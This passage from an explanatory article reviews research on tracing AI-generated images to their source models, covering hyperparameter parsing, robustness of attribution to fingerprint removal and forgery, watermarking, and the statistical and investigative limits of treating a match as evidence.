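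Parsing gave an accuracy of 80.6% at the best threshold, higher than the 76.9% from comparing the fingerprints directly. But errors were most frequent when both images came from the same unseen generator, the case that matters most in a search for a coordinated campaign using an unfamiliar tool.

These tests, including the one that produced the 80.6% figure, are in Section 4.5, which DARPA's funding did not cover. Facebook AI also partly funded the paper. The same section repeated an attribution test by Yu and colleagues, and the fingerprint network scored 99.66% on CelebA and 99.84% on LSUN. In detecting face-swap videos in the Celeb-DF dataset, a network that started from the parsing system had an AUC of 64.3%, compared with 69.6% for one that used the fingerprint, where 50% is chance.

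### Seven diffusion models

RED116 contains no diffusion models, so Asnani and colleagues collected seven, including Stable Diffusion, GLIDE and DDPM. In each of four tests, they held back three and added the other four to the training data. The L1 error was 0.189, and the F1 scores were 0.787 for architecture choices and 0.724 for losses. Shuffled values gave an L1 error of 0.240 and F1 scores of 0.664 and 0.619.

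The table for this experiment omits the baseline of guessing the mean or most common value. This is a serious omission because all seven models have identical true values for the six architecture choices. Four of the seven models were always in the training data, so a system that merely recognised a diffusion model and repeated the values of the diffusion models it was trained on would have scored a perfect 1 on those choices. The numerical values are also nearly uniform; for example, five of the seven models have 134 layers. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think the system can tell one diffusion design from another.

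### Hyperparameters as a graph

*Tracing Hyperparameter Dependencies for Model Parsing via Learnable Graph Pooling Network*, by Xiao Guo and others in the same research group, starts from the fact that design choices depend on each other. A network with more layers usually has more weights, and a generator that uses an L1 loss rarely uses an L2 loss as well. A system that estimates each value separately can therefore return an implausible combination.

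The Learnable Graph Pooling Network (LGPN) represents hyperparameters as nodes in a graph. An arrow runs from one node to another if, among the known generators, the second property is present in more than about 45% of those that have the first. LGPN processes an image in three steps:

1. An image network extracts the generator's traces. One of its branches keeps the full resolution throughout, because shrinking an image can erase faint patterns.
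2. Each node receives its own set of features from the image, then updates them using the features of the nodes linked to it.
3. The network merges related nodes into larger ones, so that L1 and L2 become a single "pixel-level loss" node, for example. It passes information between these larger nodes and then restores the original ones to make its predictions.

LGPN predicts 37 labels, but they cover the same properties as the 25 parameters the older system predicted. The ten losses and nine numerical parameters are unchanged. Guo and colleagues split the other six parameters, which are architecture choices, into 18 yes-or-no labels, so the type of normalisation becomes four labels, one for each type. They also divided each numerical parameter's range into three intervals with a node for each, which brings the graph to 55 nodes.

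Their dataset, RED140, also has 1,000 images per generator. It drops some of the RED116 generators and adds diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion XL. They tested both systems on both datasets:

| Dataset and measure | Older system | LGPN |
|---|---|---|
| RED116, L1 error | 0.149 | 0.130 |
| RED116, architecture F1 | 0.718 | 0.727 or 0.743 |
| RED116, loss F1 | 0.813 | 0.841 |
| RED140, L1 error | 0.139 | 0.120 |
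| RED140, architecture F1 | 0.730 | 0.795 |
| RED140, loss F1 | 0.805 | 0.846 |

The paper gives two different figures for LGPN's architecture F1 on RED116. LGPN is better on every measure with either figure, but it still falls short of the levels needed for practical use.

Scores on the two datasets are not comparable. Layer counts in RED140 go up to 717, so the same L1 error represents many more layers. LGPN's error for the number of layers was 0.147, which is about 105 layers if the scale covers the full range. The same image network without the graph had an error of 0.149, so the graph barely helped here. Guo and colleagues attribute LGPN's higher architecture F1 on RED140 to the diffusion models, whose similar designs make the answers easier to predict. They give no baseline for RED140 that always predicts the mean or most common value, so it is unclear how much of the score comes from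 the image.

Even the labels used to score predictions are uncertain. Asnani and colleagues say DDPM and GLIDE use instance normalisation, while the RED140 tables list both as using batch normalisation. The same prediction could therefore be correct under one set of labels and wrong under the other.

LGPN's most useful result may again be the comparison of two images. On RED140 it correctly judged whether two images shared a generator in 85.9% of cases, two or three percentage points more than the older system. With the threshold set to give 5% false alarms, it found 77.2% of the true matches. This is accurate enough to suggest leads, but not to search a large collection on its own. A set of 100 portraits contains 4,950 pairs, so even if no two portraits shared a source, a 5% false alarm rate would link almost 250 pairs. Raw-Patch Attribution can also group images from unseen generators into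 families without estimating any hyperparameters, so the grouping alone is not evidence that parsing is necessary.

### Current text-to-image models

Little published work tries to infer the architecture of a current text-to-image model from its images. The 37 labels suit older GANs better. They do not cover the text encoder, the autoencoder or whether the main network is a transformer. They also omit the number of denoising steps, the scheduler and the guidance scale, so neither system can estimate the settings a user chose. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that LGPN cannot predict a hyperparameter outside its list, and suggest adding nodes for new ones. Training it would then require the true values for enough generators, which are difficult to find when companies keep their designs private.

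In *GPT-ImgEval*, Yan, Ye and colleagues (2025) addressed the much coarser question of whether the final stage of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which produces the pixels, was a diffusion model or an autoregressive one. They trained a classifier on images from both types of model and applied it to GPT-4o's images, which it consistently labelled as diffusion. They concluded that GPT-4o probably combines an autoregressive model with a diffusion decoder.

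*VTBench* (2025) studied the model's behaviour and reached a different conclusion. When asked to copy unreadable text exactly, GPT-4o tended to turn it into coherent words, as if a language model were shaping the picture. The study took this as a sign of a unified autoregressive design rather than a diffusion pipeline. Both accounts include an autoregressive model but differ over how it produces pixels. This behaviour doesn't settle the question, since a language model could alter the text before a diffusion decoder draws it.

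The classifier's result is more direct evidence about the decoder, but the classifier had only two labels and would have assigned one of them to any design. Yan and colleagues also suspect that GPT-4o enlarges its images in a separate step, which leaves its own traces. If the classifier responded to those traces, its result could reflect the enlargement rather than the decoder.

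## How far can an attribution be trusted as evidence?

Almost all the scores so far come from images that nobody had altered to mislead an analyst. Raw-Patch Attribution held up fairly well when Livne and colleagues compressed, blurred, resized and cropped its test images, but these changes do not target the fingerprint. An image whose maker expects somebody to trace it is a harder test, and RED was about people who deceive on purpose and may hide their tools.

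### Removal and forgery

In *Smudged Fingerprints*, Yao and Juarez (2026) carried out the largest evaluation of this kind up to then. They trained each of 14 published fingerprinting methods to identify which of 12 face generators (six GANs, three variational autoencoders and three diffusion models) had produced an image, and then attacked it. A removal attack succeeds when the method no longer attributes the image to its true generator, and a forgery attack succeeds when the method attributes it to a different generator that the attacker chose beforehand. The changes to the image had to be practically invisible. The attacks used only images that the method had attributed correctly, so its ordinary mistakes don't count as successes.

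Some attackers had full access to the method. Others knew only which generators were candidates. The weakest knew neither the method nor the candidates, and made mild everyday edits, such as resizing an image or saving it as a JPEG.

| What the attacker knew | Removal succeeded over half the time | Forgery succeeded over half the time |
|---|---|---|
| The whole method | 13 of 14 methods | 6 of 14 methods |
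| Only the candidate generators | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Neither | 6 of 14 | not tested |

With full access, removal succeeded more than 80% of the time against 11 of the methods. The result in the last row is arguably more worrying, because many images undergo such edits without any intent to deceive.

Accuracy on unaltered images was a poor guide to robustness. The most accurate method, a neural network, named the right source 98.5% of the time, but removal attacks always succeeded when the attacker had full access and succeeded 78% of the time without it. The noise-residual method of Marra and colleagues was right for only 66.7% of unaltered images, but attackers without access defeated it at most 13.5% of the time. Running several methods should help an analyst, because an attacker can't know which ones the analyst will use. But when the methods disagree, the analyst has no simple rule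 for choosing between them, because those that best survive an attack often make more mistakes on unaltered images.

In a closed set, removing an image's fingerprint already causes it to be attributed to the wrong generator. Forgery lets the attacker choose which generator, and this proved much harder. Without access to the attribution method, attackers' success rates ranged from 0% to 25.5%. If an image lost its fingerprint and was assigned at random to one of the 11 wrong generators, it would match the attacker's choice about 9% of the time, and forgery rates were below that for eight of the 14 methods. These attackers therefore had little control over which generator was identified. With full access, forgery succeeded more than 97% of the time against four methods.

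The risk also depended on the generator. In a statement about the study, the University of Edinburgh said that half of the generators were vulnerable to forgery, and warned that an attacker could use it to blame legitimate companies for harmful images. Images tended to be easier to attribute falsely to diffusion models and variational autoencoders, while GAN images were easier to disguise. The study tested only three diffusion models, too few to show that this pattern holds for current text-to-image systems. It also predates Raw-Patch Attribution, but that method is unlikely to be immune, since Livne and colleagues changed its attributions themselves by copying fine detail from one image into another.

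### A limit for any method that uses only pixels

A better method might resist these attacks, but a theorem in *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (Yao, 2026) limits how much better any method could be. Suppose an analyst wants to confirm that images come from a target generator, while an attacker edits images from another source to make them pass as the target's. The analyst's verifier scores every image from 0 to 1. Its margin is the average score of genuine target images minus the highest average score the attacker can achieve with the permitted edits. A margin of 1 would mean that the verifier accepts every genuine image and no edited one.

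The theorem states that the best possible margin equals the smallest total-variation distance between the target's images and the edited source images:

max margin = min TV(*P*, *Q*), where TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σₓ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|

*P*(*x*) is the probability that the target produces image *x*. *Q* is any distribution of images that the attacker can reach by editing the source's output.

In an example with only three types of image, *a*, *b* and *c*, the target produces them in the proportions (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the source in (0, 0.4, 0.6). With no edits, the distance is ½(0.5 + 0.1 + 0.6) = 0.6. A verifier can achieve this margin by accepting every *a* and *b*, since it then accepts all of the target's images and 40% of the source's.

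| Permitted edits | A closest edited source | Distance | A best verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0.4, 0.6) | 0.6 | accepts *a* and *b* |
| *c* may become *b* | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | accepts only *a* |
| *c* may become *a* or *b* | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0 | none separates them |

If *c* may become *b*, the attacker can turn every *c* into a *b*, and the first verifier would then accept everything. The analyst does better by accepting only *a*, which rejects half of the genuine images and every edited one, so the margin is 0.5. If *c* may also become *a*, the attacker can reproduce the target's proportions exactly, and no verifier can tell edited images from genuine ones.

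The proof starts from the standard fact that, against one fixed *Q*, the best verifier's margin equals the total-variation distance. The attacker will pick the *Q* that minimizes this distance. In practice, the analyst has to choose a verifier before seeing the attack, but a minimax theorem shows that the analyst can still guarantee the same margin as if they had seen it first.

None of this establishes that real generators are close together. Yao confirmed the equality by computer for a set of 64 possible images, but did not estimate the distance between real generators. That distance depends on which edits are permitted, and an attacker willing to spoil the picture a little has more of them. Even a large distance would show only that a good verifier could exist, not that any existing one is good. The theorem also doesn't cover evidence from outside the pixels, such as signed metadata.

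A verifier can fail long before it reaches this limit. Yao also tested verifiers built on CLIP features. Some of these verifiers returned their scores to anyone who submitted an image. On a set of real photographs and images from two Stable Diffusion models, attackers used these scores to eventually make every test image pass as the target they wanted. On average, the edited images scored higher than genuine images from the target. When verifiers returned only yes, no or no decision, the attacks succeeded only 0% to 9% of the time, although a better attack might succeed more often.

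### Sturdier tests and secret ones

One response is to prepare the method for damaged images, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did with SpCon in *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution*. Like AEDR, SpCon passes an image through the suspected model's autoencoder twice, but it records how the error changes in 16 frequency bands for each of the three colour channels instead of using a single ratio. It compares these 48 numbers with those of reference images, both clean and processed.

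SpCon was tested on seven models under 35 conditions, including kinds of processing that the reference images had not undergone. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a random image from the suspected model scores higher than one from elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance. SpCon averaged 0.88 with references from the suspected model alone and 0.97 when it also had references from known competing models, compared with 0.82 for AEDR. On images that had passed through three social platforms, the two SpCon figures were 0.86 and 0.97. These results are encouraging for images shared in ordinary ways, but the tests included no deliberate attempts to defeat the method. When Yao retrained a verifier on deliberately attacked images, its accuracy on unaltered images rose from 52% to 82%, but the strongest attacks still succeeded every time.

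Another response is to keep part of the test secret. *SPRINT* (Yao and Juarez, 2025) uses a secret key to pick 32 of the 196,608 colour values in a small face image. It trains one network per generator to predict the values at the secret positions from the whole image. A network trained on one generator's images predicts these values better for that generator than for others, so SPRINT attributes an image to the generator whose network makes the smallest error. An attacker who knows all of this but lacks the key can't tell which values the networks predict.

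On the same 12 face generators, SPRINT correctly attributed 99.17% of unaltered images, and attacks designed to defeat it succeeded about 1% of the time or less. It did almost as well on six versions of StyleGAN2 that differed only in training data and data augmentation. The protection weakens as the attacker learns more of the key's secret positions. Removal succeeded 16% of the time when the attacker knew half of them and 69% when the attacker knew them all. With all of them known, forgery succeeded 37% of the time.

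Yao and Juarez tested SPRINT only on faces, and against attackers who could not submit altered images to it and learn from the results. They designed it for a known set of generators that the analyst can query, so it does not solve the problem of newly released models. Its secrecy also makes it awkward to use as evidence, because an expert for the accused would want to examine the test, and every person who sees the key makes a leak more likely.

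### Watermarks

A watermark avoids some of these problems because the provider adds the signal on purpose. It can also hold more information than a fingerprint. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists a model's identity, a user's identity and a timestamp among the messages a watermark can carry. The paper also reports that China requires watermarks on AI-generated content and that the EU's AI Act provides for machine-readable ones.

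OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes how the company marks its images with signed metadata and SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. The metadata holds more detail, but the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. Anyone can upload an image to OpenAI's checker. Finding no signal proves little, because the checker does not cover other companies' images and, as OpenAI acknowledges, may miss OpenAI's own if the signal is absent or degraded.

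The main weakness of watermarks is that they need the provider's cooperation. They cannot help with images from models that never had one, and a person who runs an open model at home can leave the watermark out. An attacker may also remove a watermark or copy it onto another image, which would give a harmful picture a false origin. *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026) reports successful removal and forgery for autoregressive generators, including real photographs that triggered a generator's watermark detector.

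However, removing a watermark can leave evidence of its own. In *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) trained detectors to recognise the output of six removal tools. With a target of 1% false alarms, the detectors caught at least 99% of each tool's output. In a separate test of 750 images, only one lost its watermark, kept its quality and escaped detection. For RED, such a trace would be a useful part of the toolchain, though it would not identify the generator. The detectors had seen examples from each tool beforehand, and Goonatilake and Ateniese prove that a watermark can be removed without a trace under idealised assumptions.

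### What a match is worth

Even without an attacker, a method with a low error rate can be wrong about most of its matches. Suppose, for illustration, that one image in 200 comes from model G, and that a method recognises 95% of these but wrongly assigns 1% of all other images to G. Among 20,000 images, the method would correctly match 95 of the 100 from G and wrongly match 199 of the other 19,900. Only 95 of its 294 matches, or about 32%, would be right.

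The general formula is

share of matches that are right = *πt* / (*πt* + (1 − *π*)*e*)

where *π* is the share of images that come from G, *t* is the share of those that the method recognises, and *e* is the share of other images that it wrongly assigns to G. If other evidence had already narrowed the portrait's source to G or one equally likely alternative, *π* would be 0.5 and the same match would be right about 99% of the time. An attribution is therefore much stronger as a check on an existing suspicion than as the result of a search through a large collection.

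Yao and Juarez use the same formula to adjust SPRINT's results. In a test where SPRINT was trained on one StyleGAN2 version at a time, it recognised 95.0% of that version's images and wrongly accepted 2.2% of images from the other five. If only one image in 200 came from the claimed version, about 18% of SPRINT's matches would be correct.

The error rate *e* is hard to know outside the laboratory. Raw-Patch Attribution assigned nearly half of the images from unseen generators to one of 17 known names, an average of almost 3% per name. An error rate measured on ordinary images also does not apply when somebody has tried to frame G. An analyst who suspects forgery needs to know how often such an attempt would succeed, and success rates in the study of 14 methods ranged from 0% to almost 100%.

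### From the tool to the person

Fingerprint removal undermines DARPA's inference that an opponent who uses an unknown tool is skilled. If somebody has removed the fingerprint of a free public model from an image, an open-set system may label the image "unknown", and the analyst may then conclude that the image's maker has a tool that doesn't exist. Simply resizing the file could cause this error. The *Smudged Fingerprints* tests used only closed sets, so they don't show how often this would happen.

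Correct attributions also differ in their value as evidence. A match to a widely downloaded open model may rule out a suspect who could not have used it, but it does little to single anyone out because many people have the model. Use of the same popular model is similarly weak evidence that two accounts are linked. If a fifth of all generated portraits came from one open model, an unrelated account with a generated portrait would have a one-in-five chance of matching a portrait from that model. An investigator who found two such accounts would need other signs of coordination, such as shared wording or posting times.

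A match to a hosted service may help identify who requested the image, because the company generates images on its own servers and may have records of the account. Signed metadata can narrow the search. If the metadata is intact, OpenAI's verification service can return the issuer, the model and the time of generation. The company may also be able to test the attribution. If its records are complete and none fits the image, the match is probably a mistake or a forgery. Open models have no central record to check.

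Tracing the portrait to an account does not establish who made the profile. The account's owner may have given false details or lost control of it, and an app developer's account may serve thousands of customers. The person who generated the portrait may also have published it innocently before somebody else copied it for the profile.

An attribution would reveal the most about who made the portrait if the model were rare, such as a fine-tune that only one person has. But an attribution system can easily mistake an unseen fine-tune for a related, known model. An investigator who obtains a suspect's computer can use the model on it to generate as many reference images as the comparison needs. Since a fingerprint can be specific to one training run, a match could then tie the portrait to a particular model file, but the investigator would still have to find out who else had a copy.
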